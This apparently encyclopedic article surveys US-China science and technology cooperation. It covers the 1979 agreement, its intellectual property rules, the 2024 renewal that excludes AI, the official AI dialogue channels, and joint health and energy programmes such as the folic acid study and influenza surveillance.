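# US-China Cooperation and Dialogue on Science, Technology and AI

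## Scientific ties and rivalry since 1979

The United States and China have cooperated on science under a government agreement since 1979, and since 2024 they have also held official talks on artificial intelligence (AI). They spend more on research than any other two countries, and their companies build the most capable AI models. They are also rivals, and each government restricts what the other's scientists and companies may learn, buy or take home. The cooperation began when China was poor and its science was weak. Now that China is nearly an equal, much of the argument is over whether to continue cooperating, and in which fields.

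### From the Cold War to the summits of 2026

President Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the Science and Technology Agreement (STA) on January 31, 1979, a few weeks after the two countries established diplomatic relations. It was the first major agreement between the two governments. Deng led China in practice, though his title was vice premier (Simon and Wagner, 2025). The American motive was partly geopolitical. The US government was building ties with China to counter Soviet influence, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024).

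During the 1980s and 1990s, American officials adopted a new aim of drawing China into the global system and influencing how it developed, and they expanded scientific ties as part of that effort. Barack Obama, president from 2009 to 2017, widened cooperation further to include shared problems such as disease, energy supply and climate change.

Since around 2017, the US government has made much heavier use of tariffs, reviews of foreign investment and export controls (legal limits on selling or supplying technology to foreign buyers), according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration* (Kitajima and Okamura, 2023) measures how close two countries are by the share of their combined papers that have authors in both. By this measure, the United States and China grew closer quickly for decades and then began to move apart.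 Earlier studies date the decline from about 2019, and many observers blame the China Initiative, a US Justice Department campaign from 2018 to 2022 against what it saw as a Chinese threat to national security. Six-month extensions kept the STA in force from August 2023 until it lapsed in August 2024. That December, the two governments extended it for five years.

Since late 2025 the two leaders have again managed relations directly. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, for the first time in six years, and then three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Beijing they committed to "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House added "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", which Chinese accounts left out. By September China had adopted similar wording. Xinhua's *China and the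 United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the state news agency's list of results from the Washington meeting, includes the phrase with "respect" added at the front.

### How far China has caught up

Among the countries that report research and development (R&D) spending to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, China rose from seventh place in 1991 to second by 2021, behind the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its spending grew from $13.1 billion in 1991 to $462.6 billion in 2018, according to *Is China a Global Leader in Research and Development?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. For 2021 the US National Science Board, which advises the president and Congress, counted $806 billion for the United States and $668 billion for China, the news service Science|Business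 reported. CSIS's *China's Drive for Leadership in Global Research and Development* reports that China's share of world R&D spending rose from under 5% in 2000 to over 24% in 2020, while the American share fell from nearly 40% to just under 31%.

Whether China now spends more on R&D than the United States depends on how one converts yuan into dollars. Economists usually compare R&D spending at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. On that measure, the OECD (2026) found that China passed the United States in 2024. Hourihan's *It's Official* puts the totals at $1.03 trillion for China and $1.01 trillion for the United States. The National Science Board has since acknowledged the finding, according to Agarwal's *U.S. Strengths in Science Persist, But China's Momentum Is Growing*.

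China's lead is thin, though, and a small change in the conversion rate removes it. The OECD now estimates that 3.5 yuan buy in China what one dollar buys in the United States, which puts Chinese R&D spending at 102% of American spending. At the 2020 rate of 4 yuan to the dollar, the figure is between 90% and 95%, and at market exchange rates it is about half. The OECD also warns that these parity rates are designed for comparing whole economies, not research, so a gap of two percentage points is not strong evidence that either country spends more.

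China's National Bureau of Statistics still ranks the country second in R&D spending, according to Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026). The bureau put the 2025 total at 3.93 trillion yuan, up 8.2% from the year before and equal to 2.8% of GDP. That is about $584.5 billion at the exchange rate, or roughly $1.1 trillion at 3.5 yuan to the dollar. Basic research, the kind that scientists publish most freely, received 283 billion yuan, or about 7%, although it grew faster than the rest. Companies accounted for 77% of the spending, and a science agreement between governments has little effect on R&D done inside companies.

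Spending figures alone do not show how much China's research has achieved. Hourihan points to Chinese records in nuclear fusion, a prototype quantum communications network and Chinese institutions' high rankings for scientific papers, while the Congressional Research Service notes that some American and Chinese experts doubt the quality of part of this research. Still, nobody disputes that Chinese science is getting stronger, and both sides of the American debate use this to support their case. Supporters of the STA argue that American researchers have more to gain from a strong partner than they had from a weak one. Sceptics answer that China used its American ties to fill gaps in its own abilities, and may shut Americans out of the fields where it no longer needs them. Spending figures cannot resolve this disagreement because it concerns how China will use its scientific strength.

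### Strategic competition and research security

Strategic competition is a long rivalry over power, security and technology in which each government treats the other's gains as a possible loss of its own. Treating gains this way damages science. A joint battery project that left both countries better off would ordinarily count as a success, but an official who thinks in terms of strategic competition will also ask which country gained more and whether that country's army can use the batteries.

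The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used the phrase "strategic competition" to describe the relationship. The second Trump administration has mostly dropped it and says instead that it seeks a "balance of power" and a "stable peace" with China. Its National Security Strategy of December 2025 does not explicitly identify China as a competitor. But the Congressional Research Service observes that much of what both governments do still fits strategic competition. The House of Representatives has kept a select committee with those words in its name, and China has answered American tariffs with export controls, including on rare earths. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that big disputes over AI chips and export controls remained even at the warm meeting in Shenzhen.

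Research security refers to rules meant to keep sensitive knowledge from reaching foreign governments through research ties. These rules may, for example, require scientists to disclose foreign funding or bar laboratories from working with certain partners. American concerns are about people as much as documents. The National Academies' *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage* (2022) describes Chinese efforts to acquire technology developed elsewhere and to attract top talent, and discusses the large numbers of Chinese students and researchers in American laboratories. It adds that many of them stay in the United States to work. Rules that exclude researchers to prevent possible leaks may therefore also exclude future American scientists.

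China also guards its research. It has restricted foreign access to data, and in November 2024 it detained Youlin Chen, a Chinese-born American seismologist, whom it later charged with espionage. The US State Department considers the detention wrongful.

Cooperation continues under these conditions, but over a narrower range. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) describes it as "more selective and layered", with a focus on non-sensitive research, academic exchange and global problems. CGTN has an interest in showing that ties are healthy, so its modest description suggests that cooperation really has narrowed.

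### Cooperation, dialogue and agreement

News reports often use "cooperation", "dialogue" and "agreement" interchangeably. Cooperation is joint work, such as two teams running an experiment or two police forces pursuing a case. Dialogue is an exchange of views that does not require either party to act afterward. An agreement is a commitment to do something or to refrain from doing it.

The list of results that Xinhua published after the Washington summit includes cooperation, a planned dialogue and a planned communication channel. The two countries' drug enforcement agencies had solved cases together and caught dozens of suspects. The governments had done no such joint work on AI, but they agreed to set up a dialogue on its risks and benefits and a direct channel through which either government would warn the other of a serious AI incident. The Chinese call the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.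 The White House prefers "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The result of the Shenzhen meeting was even less concrete. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides agreed to map out an action plan for strategic stability later.

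It is hard to tell much about what American and Chinese scientists are doing from news that their countries have "agreed on AI" or that their science agreement has lapsed. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* calls the STA an umbrella agreement, meaning that it provides a framework for joint work but does not oblige anyone to do any. The STA governs the American government's own scientific work with China, so a professor in Ohio can write a paper with a colleague in Shanghai without it.

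### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by how official they are, and Track 1 refers to official talks between governments. In September 2026, for example, American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during their eighth round of trade consultations, according to a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The spokesman called it the first AI dialogue under that arrangement, though officials had already met on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

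Track 2 talks are meetings between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held Track 2 talks on AI and national security since 2019.

Track 1.5 talks are unofficial, but some serving officials take part. The US-China Political Dialogue, which met in Beijing in November 2026, seems to fit, although Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026) does not use the term. The head of the Chinese Communist Party's International Department took part, and people from Chinese government departments, think tanks and universities attended. The American guests came from political parties, business and foreign-policy circles.

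Dialogue runs on more than one track because people with the authority to commit a government are rarely free to explore ideas. Serving officials must keep to what their government has approved. Retired generals and computer scientists can try out an idea and drop it the next day, but they cannot make promises for a government. The line between official and unofficial tracks is also less clear on the Chinese side, because Chinese universities and think tanks are closer to the state than most American ones. The same meeting may therefore be a private conversation for the Americans and closer to official business for the Chinese.

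### Who is responsible

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the American executive agent for the STA. OSTP is a small advisory office, whereas its counterpart, China's Ministry of Science and Technology, is a full ministry. The heads of the two bodies lead the full meetings of a joint commission that plans and coordinates the work. The State Department negotiates and oversees American science agreements with China and other countries. Other agencies do the research, especially the departments of Agriculture, Energy, and Health and Human Services, which have the most agreements under the STA, according to the Congressional Research Service.

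Talks on AI have followed a different route. At Busan, Trump and Xi set up two channels between senior officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the one on economic matters, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, lead the one on political matters. The Congressional Research Service calls these "tracks", which can be confusing because both are official and so belong to Track 1. China's Foreign Ministry had led the Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024, but by September 2026 AI had moved to the economic channel. Bessent set out the American position before the Shenzhen summit, saying that the two countries would keep competing in AI but had to work together to reduce the risks and avoid misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

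This makes officials whose main business is tariffs responsible for AI safety. One advantage is that Bessent and He meet often and their leaders listen to them. But the arrangement also makes it easier to bargain over one subject to gain concessions on another. Former American officials already objected to such bargaining when the Trump administration allowed the chip maker Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, saying the administration was negotiating over national security in return for trade concessions.

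## The government agreement on science and technology

The Science and Technology Agreement (STA) is decades older than the summit channels now used for AI talks, and it deals with smaller matters. The USC US-China Institute's *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange, Jan. 31, 1979* reproduces the full original text, which has eleven short articles and does not itself start any research. President Carter could sign the agreement without a Senate vote because it is not a treaty requiring ratification.

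### Permission without obligation

Article 1 of the 1979 agreement commits the two governments to "develop cooperation", but the text leaves the specifics optional. Cooperation "may be undertaken" in agriculture, energy, space, health, environment, earth sciences and engineering, and it may take the form of exchanges of scientists, shared information, joint research or conferences. No article sets a number of projects or a sum of money, so if neither government proposed anything for five years, it would be hard to show that either had broken the agreement.

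The projects themselves operate under smaller agreements. The Congressional Research Service estimates that about 30 protocols between agencies and 40 sub-agreements accompany the STA, in fields that include nuclear safety, transportation and metrology (the science of measurement). The National Academies' *China Bound, Revised* (1994) reprints one such agreement, in which the US Information Agency and China's State Education Commission agreed on educational exchanges "subject to" the STA. The US also uses this structure with other countries. It has about 60 science agreements with foreign partners and more than 2,000 sub-agreements under them.

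Each accord sets out who pays for its activities. Under Article 5, the partners bear costs "as mutually agreed", and all activities depend on the availability of funds. The agreement creates no common fund, so a budget cut by either government can end a project even while the agreement stays in force. Scientists may publish their results through the usual channels unless their accord provides otherwise.

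The joint commission is the only standing body. Under the 1979 text, it is to meet once a year, alternating between the two countries. In practice, it has held a full meeting about every two years, and a smaller executive secretariat has met in the years in between. The commission can recommend projects but has no money to run them.

### Who owns an invention

The present rules on who may patent the results of joint US-China research, and where, come largely from the State Department's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018). The two governments signed this protocol, which includes a new annex on intellectual property, in September 2018.

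If the researchers who create an invention all work for or are sponsored by one side, that side owns it. If they come from both, the two sides own it jointly. Unless the partners agree otherwise, each side may use the invention, and license it to others, within its own territory. They negotiate rights for the rest of the world, and may take into account how much each contributed and how much effort each put into securing legal protection. The annex has separate rules for visiting researchers, meaning people who work at a foreign institution on projects that the institution alone has planned. Their employer and their host can agree on ownership before the visit. If they do not, the host's policies determine what the visitor receives.

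The annex also limits the freedom to publish. A side whose researchers invent something must promptly tell the other, which may ask in writing for a delay in publication while it protects its rights. The delay cannot exceed six months unless both sides agree to a longer one. Each government receives a free worldwide licence to translate, copy and distribute articles, reports and books.

Enforcement is weaker than these rules suggest. The institutions involved first try to settle a dispute themselves, and then the governments try. Binding arbitration requires both governments' consent, so a government that expects to lose can refuse. The remedy is firmer when a project is likely to produce something that one country's law does not protect. In that case, if three months of talks fail, either side can end the project. The annex applies only to the STA, though a footnote confirms that it covers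 the Clean Energy Research Center, a large joint programme that dates from 2009.

### The conflict with China's import rules

The annex conflicted with a Chinese regulation on technology imports. Under the regulation, an improvement to imported technology belonged to whoever made it, and the foreign supplier was liable if the technology infringed somebody else's rights. Mark Cohen, an American specialist in Chinese intellectual property law, has followed the problem for years on the blog China IPR.

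Cohen interprets the ownership rule as giving China any improvement made in China. The rule does not mention nationality, but the Chinese partner that receives a foreign technology is usually the one that improves it there. An American laboratory that brought its own sensor to a joint project, expecting shared ownership under the STA, might find that its partner alone owned the improved sensor. The US patent office raised the discrepancy with congressional auditors, who reported it in 2016.

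The State Council, China's cabinet, had issued the import rules, while a single ministry had negotiated the STA. In Cohen's view, the rules therefore outranked the agreement, and the ministry could not resolve the conflict between them alone. The United States challenged the rules at the World Trade Organization in March 2018, and China revised them a year later.

The September 2018 protocol fell between those two events. Cohen argues that it "side-stepped" the import rules by leaving ownership to negotiation and to each researcher's status. This slightly understates what the protocol did, because its annex also has a clause under which rules on inbound technology licensing "shall not impede" either side from obtaining its share. But if Cohen is right about rank, a Chinese court could have applied the import rules anyway. The trade case probably did more for American inventors than the clause.

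### Short extensions and a lapse

The governments also began repeatedly missing deadlines during the intellectual property talks. The agreement was due to expire in April 2016, and they extended it by a year to negotiate the annex, according to a US government library's catalogue note on the *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (1979). The State Department published a further extension from January 2018, and its *Protocol between the United States of America and China extending the Agreement* (2018) records another that June. The Congressional Research Service gives June 27, 2018 as the date of the new intellectual property terms, but that is the date of this last short extension. The agreement then expired on August 26, and officials signed its replacement about four weeks later and backdated it.

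Much the same happened at the end of the next term. Reuters reported in August 2023 that the State Department wanted six months to "amend and strengthen" the deal, without committing to a longer extension. Officials signed the six-month extension, listed as *Scientific and technical cooperation* (2023), on August 31, four days after the old term was due to end. VOA's *US-China Science, Tech Pact Is Renewed for Another Six Months* reports a second extension in February 2024. The STA lapsed when that extension ended on August 27.

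McKenzie (2024), in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*, dates the lapse to August 2023, a year earlier than the Congressional Research Service does. The later date is better because two short extensions followed the last full five-year term, which ended in August 2023.

The protocol that the governments signed on December 13, 2024 backdated the new five-year term to the day the STA lapsed, so formally there was no gap. Until the signing, the lapse affected scientists differently depending on the accord they worked under. Under Article 11 of the 1979 text, accords remain valid even if the STA ends. But some accords run only as long as the STA does, and the 2018 protocol had to extend those along with it.

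### The protocol of December 2024

The State Department published the new text in April 2025. Washington had sought all the main changes, according to CSIS, and the largest narrowed the agreement's scope. Under the 1979 text, both governments were to encourage contacts between universities as well as agencies, and Beijing took it as support for scientific ties of every kind. The new text covers only work between the two governments in the natural sciences.

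The State Department's announcement, quoted in The Peninsula, narrowed the scope further. The amended agreement "covers only basic research" and "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies", the US government's term for fields it treats as vital to national security, including AI. *Renewed US-China science pact advances cooperation, despite tech wars* (Zhang, 2024) lists quantum computing, AI and cybersecurity as excluded. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), published in a Chinese state magazine, also names AI, so the two sides seem to understand the exclusion the same way.

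The agreement still covers fields such as weather, oceanography and geology. VOA's *US, China sign 5-year amended agreement on science and technology cooperation* reports that the State Department also mentioned tsunami warnings, influenza data, air quality, agriculture and pest control.

New terms on safety respond to American fears for scholars doing fieldwork in China. The text calls for the "safety, well-being and fair treatment of scientists". The promise that each government will use its "best efforts" to let the other's people and equipment in and out promptly is almost word for word Article 7 of the 1979 agreement, although CSIS presents it as new. The next article of the new text adds that neither government "should arbitrarily detain, harass, abuse, or coercively threaten" anyone, or stop anyone from leaving the country, in connection with work under the STA.

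The clause is unusually blunt for a science agreement, but it uses "should", which drafters of international agreements generally choose for something softer than the binding duty of "shall". It also protects people only in connection with STA projects, so it would not help a visiting scientist such as Youlin Chen, the seismologist whom China detained a month before the signing, unless the visit was part of one.

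A new annex gives agencies a way to exchange government data on reciprocal terms if they choose to. Sharing data from China has become harder since the country's Data Security Law of 2021, and VOA notes that it is still unclear what protection American researchers would have when moving Chinese data abroad.

The protocol also adds a procedure for disputes and allows either side to cancel a project over "bad faith action" by the other. Within the US government, an agency that wants to work with a Chinese counterpart must now submit its proposal to the State Department, and then to a wider review led by the White House. Han and Razdan report in *Seminal US-China science pact renewed for 5 years with 'guardrails' for researchers* that this review also covers existing projects. According to Space War, an American official described the package as the "most robust" set of security guard rails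 on any government science cooperation with China.

### Two hypothetical projects under the 2024 rules

The following projects are hypothetical. Their outcomes are inferences from the published terms and from officials' statements, because neither government has released a decision on a real proposal.

Suppose the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and its Chinese counterpart want to pool genetic sequences of influenza viruses and study how strains spread each winter. Both are government bodies, so the project fits the agreement. It is also basic research, and the State Department has named influenza data as something the STA supports. The CDC sends the proposal to the State Department, and other agencies review it. They might object if part of the plan went beyond basic research, such as developing a commercial test. If they approve, the partners write an accord on costs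 and data.

The project has now passed every American test, but Chinese data law may still block it by preventing the sequences from leaving the country. If the joint team finds a new way to identify strains, both sides own the invention and each may use it in its own country. Either side can delay the paper for up to six months. If the Chinese agency later stops sending sequences, the CDC can open a dispute.

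Now suppose that a US Energy Department laboratory and a Chinese government institute want to develop a faster way to train image-recognition models. These partners also qualify, but the project could not go ahead under the STA because its purpose is to develop AI. This would be true even if the work were basic research with nothing secret in it and all its results were public. The project would be ruled out before the scientists discussed who pays or who owns the result. University researchers could pursue the same idea outside the STA if they followed export controls and their funders' rules.

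Other projects would be harder to classify. An influenza team might use machine learning to forecast outbreaks, and the State Department's wording excludes developing such technologies but does not mention using them as tools. A joint study of how AI models fail is also not clearly "development", though a cautious reviewer could object that the findings would help both countries build better models. The published terms do not settle either case, so the decision would depend heavily on the reviewers.

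### Whether the agreement favours China

Critics of the STA argue that China used it to catch up. Their best-known figure comes from US patent officials, who in 2017 identified more than 400 Chinese patents that stemmed from STA projects and that China had commercialised without any commercial benefit to the United States. Critics also call China an unreliable partner. According to the Congressional Research Service, China reportedly withheld influenza strains that American vaccine makers needed, and in 2019 it cut off access to US-funded coronavirus work in Wuhan. Some worry that even harmless-looking research has military uses. In 2023 Representative Elise Stefanik and other lawmakers objected to farm research with Chinese partners because an army could also use the techniques for analysing drone images of irrigated fields.

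The patent figure is striking but incomplete, because nobody has compared it with what Americans patented or learned from the same projects. It also predates the 2018 annex, so it reflects the old ownership rules. The complaints about withheld strains and closed laboratories are harder to answer, because the agreement doesn't oblige either country to cooperate and so offers little remedy when China stops.

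Supporters say that leaving the STA would harm American science more than it would harm China. The agreement has given American researchers access to large groups of patients and decades-long health studies, as well as some protection while they work in China. CSIS adds that joint work lets the United States see what is happening in Chinese science. *From Collaboration to Controversy*, a history from the University of California San Diego, finds that American officials always saw benefits for their own country, though these changed over time from "strategic security advantages" to technology sales. It suggests that a narrower agreement might serve diplomacy better by leaving out sensitive subjects.

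The evidence on what the US would lose by leaving the agreement is indirect. CSIS cites research that found American scientific productivity fell broadly as contacts with China declined after 2018. But the STA was in force for most of that time, and it governs only the US government's own work. The research therefore reflects a general worsening of relations between scientists and cannot show how much worse things would get without the agreement. The clearer loss would be data that only governments hold, such as readings from earthquake sensors, an example a US official gave in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

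Cohen wants an agreement but thinks the 2024 text is poor. By his account, it leaves out private companies, which are often more exposed than government scientists when political relations worsen. It also does not provide for sharing information on patents from joint work, so the dispute over who profits will continue without good data. Nor does it address some older Chinese practices, including anonymous patent filings and a 1986 rule that requires Chinese scholars abroad to tell their embassy about certain inventions.

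Cohen's most technical objection concerns translation. The English text makes cooperation subject to each country's "laws and regulations". The Chinese version renders "regulations" with a word for a lower class of rule, which ministries can issue and which does not bind courts. Cohen fears that this could let the old import rules return indirectly. Cohen reports no attempt to do this, but a careful check of the translation should have caught the error. Cohen still considers the agreement, a "narrow and weak bridge", better than none.

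*USCBC Applauds the Extension of the Science and Technology Agreement* (2024), a statement by the US-China Business Council, an American business group, was more favorable and praised the agreement's "robust" protection of intellectual property. But the council issued it on the day of the signing, months before the text was public, whereas Cohen had read the text.

Republicans in Congress objected mainly to the timing. John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said that the outgoing Biden administration was trying to limit what its successor could do. Lawmakers had asked for a halt until Donald Trump took office, according to The Washington Times (2024). The House had also passed a bill requiring at least 15 days' notice to Congress before any renewal, according to *House Passes Barr's Legislation to Strengthen Oversight* from the Office of Congressman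 Barr. Congress had a stronger tool until 2016, when it repealed a requirement that several departments and the CIA report every two years on what the STA did for China's economy and military.

### Under the new text in 2025 and 2026

As far as is publicly known, the second Trump administration has left the agreement in place, but it has dismantled the office that looked after it. In April 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who as a senator had opposed renewing science cooperation with China, announced a reorganisation of the State Department. Within days, staff were saying that it would close the Office of Science and Technology Cooperation, according to Science|Business' *US set to close office responsible for global science and technology deals* (2025). The office negotiated American science agreements with countries around the world, so the closure was not aimed specifically at China.

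FedScoop's *State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated* reported that the department "eliminated entirely" the office and its roughly 17 staff in July. The department had told Congress that its cyber bureau would take over the work, but then laid off people there too. Some employees had been handing their duties to colleagues who lost their jobs on the same day. In Nextgov's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* (2025), a former official also described the office as largely gone. Most of these accounts come from people who lost their jobs, and a department spokesperson said that essential staff and work had moved elsewhere.

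*State Department Poised to Close S&T Cooperation Office* (McKenzie, 2025) explains that federal law requires agencies to consult the State Department before making international agreements, and that nearly all science agreements went through this office. The 2024 rules added another review. After the closure, a weather or farm agency that wants to work with China under the STA therefore faces more checks, with fewer specialists in the State Department to carry them out.

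There is little sign of new projects. In 2025 CSIS described cooperation between the governments as "highly constrained", and blamed wider export controls and cuts to American research funding as well as the agreement's narrower scope. There is no public record of the joint commission meeting in 2025 or 2026. China's equivalent commission with Britain met in Beijing in November 2025, with a British minister as co-chair, according to the UK government's *Joint statement from the 11th UK and China Joint Commission Meeting* (2025).

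In May 2026, CGTN cited youth programmes, science education and the renewal of the STA as evidence that scientific ties were alive. One of its photographs showed students from Muscatine High School, in Iowa, discussing uses of AI with students in the Chinese city of Shijiazhuang, though the two countries' government laboratories could not have used the STA to develop AI together.

The current term ends in late August 2029, about seven months after the next American president takes office. The agreement does not renew automatically, so US officials will have to negotiate an extension without the office that used to handle those negotiations.

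## Joint government programmes on health, climate and energy

The STA has been the legal basis for much of the two governments' joint work on health and energy. The largest programmes dealt with birth defects, influenza, clean energy and climate change. Their results varied widely. Health agencies around the world used the findings of a 1990s vitamin study, while American funding of coronavirus research in Wuhan ended with a ten-year ban on the Chinese laboratory.

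### Folic acid and birth defects

In 1983 Yan Renying, a professor of obstetrics at Beijing Medical University, feared that too many babies were dying in Shunyi, a county on the edge of Beijing. She asked the World Health Organization (WHO) for help, and it sent an epidemiologist on loan from the CDC. About a third of the deaths came from neural tube defects such as spina bifida, in which the brain or spine fails to form properly in the first weeks of pregnancy. The county's rate of these defects was 7.3 per 1,000 births, according to a history published by the China Research Center.

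CDC scientists already suspected a vitamin deficiency, but a trial in the United States would have taken a decade or more because cases were rare. American women who heard of the trial could also have bought vitamins themselves, which would have spoiled the comparison. China had about a quarter of the world's cases but few trained epidemiologists. Despite this good fit, the two institutions needed eight years to win over officials and find the money.

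The CDC supplied expertise in study methods, and two of its epidemiologists moved to Beijing for several years. The university ran the fieldwork, which relied on more than 16,000 Chinese health workers in 30 counties and cities. *RJ Berry and the China Study on Folic Acid* (2012) describes how village doctors visited the women every month, brought a new bottle of pills and counted those left in the old one.

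From 1993 to 1995, health workers in two regions of China, a northern one with high rates of neural-tube defects and a southern one with low rates, asked women to take 400 micrograms of folic acid a day from their premarital examination until the end of the third month of pregnancy. Robert Berry of the CDC, Li Zhu of Beijing Medical University and their colleagues published the results in *Prevention of neural-tube defects with folic acid in China* (1999), which compared 130,142 women who took the pills at some point with 117,689 who took none. In the north, the rate of defects was 4.8 per 1,000 pregnancies among women who took no folic acid and 1.0 among those who took it around the time of conception. In the south, the rates were 1.0 and 0.6, a reduction of 41%. The often-quoted 85% reduction applies only to northern women who took more than 80% of their pills.

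The researchers did not assign women to groups at random, although the study is sometimes called a trial. Women who took the pills may therefore have eaten better or seen doctors more often. The southern estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 64%. The northern difference is much harder to attribute to these problems, and it fits other evidence. *Socioeconomic inequality in periconceptional folic acid supplementation in China* cites a review of such supplements that found a 72% reduction in risk.

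Folic acid probably helped more in the north because diets there contained less folate, according to *Folic acid supplements and perinatal mortality in China*. The southern result mattered more for Americans because the region's usual rate was close to that of the United States, as the CDC (2005) pointed out.

After the campaign ended as planned, researchers kept following more than 200,000 of the families. In 2009 China added folic acid for rural women to its package of public health services. Cases still occur, and *Influence of folic acid knowledge on effective folic acid intake* gives an average of about 6 per 10,000 for mainland China but almost 40 for the north-western province of Gansu.

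### Influenza surveillance and withheld samples

Influenza viruses mutate constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples from many countries. Samples from China are especially important because so many people, pigs and poultry live close together there. The CDC and Chinese scientists first discussed joint surveillance in 1978, before the STA existed, and signed a formal agreement in 1989. The Americans provided money and training, and the Chinese sent hundreds of samples a year to the CDC in Atlanta.

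The influenza programme grew after SARS, a deadly new coronavirus disease, spread from southern China in 2003. *A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration* (Shu, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes how the two sides divided the work from 2004 to 2014. China paid for most of the expansion, including the equivalent of $46 million in 2009. The US CDC stationed staff in Beijing, helped check laboratory quality and introduced new testing methods. It trained 15 Chinese specialists in Atlanta, and the Chinese influenza centre trained more than 2,500 people in China with American support. The Chinese network grew from 8 laboratories in 2000 to 408 in 2014, when it processed about 455,000 specimens, twelve times as many as in 2006.

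Shu and colleagues mostly worked for the two agencies and were evaluating their own programme. Their figures also measure testing capacity, which is easier to count than illnesses prevented. But the system worked in two emergencies. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the CDC shared the genetic sequence of the new virus, and Chinese scientists used it to make test kits. In 2013, the Chinese centre identified the first human case of H7N9 bird flu, told the WHO within a week of receiving the specimen and shared the virus with laboratories abroad.

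Investigating an outbreak inside China was much harder. In *The Key Role of Multilateral Coordination in the U.S.-China Health Relationship*, Seligsohn recounts a 1998 WHO mission to southern China to look for the source of an earlier bird flu. The authorities closed the live-bird markets and showed the visitors a video of a modern farm. One person told Seligsohn the trip was a "complete whitewash". During SARS, local officials hid cases even from the government in Beijing. A WHO team that included CDC experts waited eleven days for permission to visit the affected province, and received it the day after the WHO issued its toughest travel warning.

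Once China asked for help, about 40 CDC staff travelled on UN documents to join the WHO's office in Beijing. Seligsohn argues that this kind of arrangement made American help easier for China to accept. The WHO could also threaten China's economy with travel warnings without singling the country out, because it issued them for other countries too.

The most serious dispute over samples concerned H7N9, which China had shared quickly in 2013. *China Has Withheld Samples of a Dangerous Flu Virus* (Baumgaertner, 2018) reported that China had sent the United States no samples for over a year, despite repeated requests. The virus was changing fast, so older samples were a poor substitute. *China Has Been Withholding Bird Flu Samples for a Year* (Fleishman, 2018) reported that the virus killed about 40% of the people who caught it, though it had not spread readily from birds to humans.

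The general quarrel between the two governments may partly explain the dispute over H7N9 samples. According to Seligsohn, health ties began to weaken in the later Obama years, seemed on track early in Trump's first term and were deteriorating by 2018. China was already withholding samples by the summer of 2017, so the later deterioration may have prolonged the dispute but did not start it.

Both governments then made cooperation harder. The United States deeply cut two CDC programmes in China, and China began requiring research data to pass through government centres before foreigners could use them. When COVID-19 appeared, the remaining American staff had no regular contact with China's disease control agency. Chinese scientists still published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020. Seligsohn also faults the US government for making little use of what an American expert learned on a WHO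 mission to China that February.

### American money in Wuhan

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, supported coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through grants to EcoHealth Alliance. This American non-profit passed some of the money to the institute and was supposed to monitor the work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, traced seven such payments to the institute and two other Chinese institutions between 2014 and 2021. They came to just over $2 million, according to GAO's *Federal Research*.

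Oversight was poor before relations broke down. One experiment produced more virus growth than the grant allowed and was not immediately reported to NIH. NIH learned of it from a progress report whose absence it had failed to follow up on for nearly two years, according to *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. EcoHealth disputes both that the report was late and that the experiment showed enhanced growth.

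China more likely cut off the Wuhan work in 2020 than in 2019, the year the Congressional Research Service gives. The inspector general reports that the institute cooperated for several years and stopped after the COVID-19 outbreak, which the WHO did not learn of until December 31, 2019.

The United States also pulled out. The Intercept (2023) reported that NIH terminated the grant to EcoHealth in April 2020 under pressure from the Trump administration. NIH later reinstated the grant but immediately suspended it, and the inspector general judged the original termination improper. The Washington Examiner reported that NIH twice asked for the Wuhan institute's laboratory notebooks and original files and never received them. NIH ended the institute's share of the grant in August 2022. In September 2023, the health department barred the institute from American funding for ten years, according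 to Stieber (2024).

Without those notebooks, outsiders cannot check what the laboratory did with American money. CDC staff in the influenza programme worked with Chinese colleagues in Beijing, whereas NIH had no direct relationship with the Wuhan institute and relied on EcoHealth to get the institute's records. Since January 2024, NIH has required foreign laboratories in this position to provide notebooks and data at least once a year. NIH should now learn of a refusal sooner, but it cannot force a laboratory in China to comply.

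### The Clean Energy Research Center

The American and Chinese presidents set up the Clean Energy Research Center (CERC) in November 2009. Universities, government laboratories and companies in each country formed its research teams, and CERC had no building of its own. The teams worked on clean coal, clean vehicles and energy-efficient buildings, and later on trucks and the links between energy and water. The two countries planned to contribute equally to $150 million in funding over five years, according to the U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center (2011). Each government paid its own researchers.

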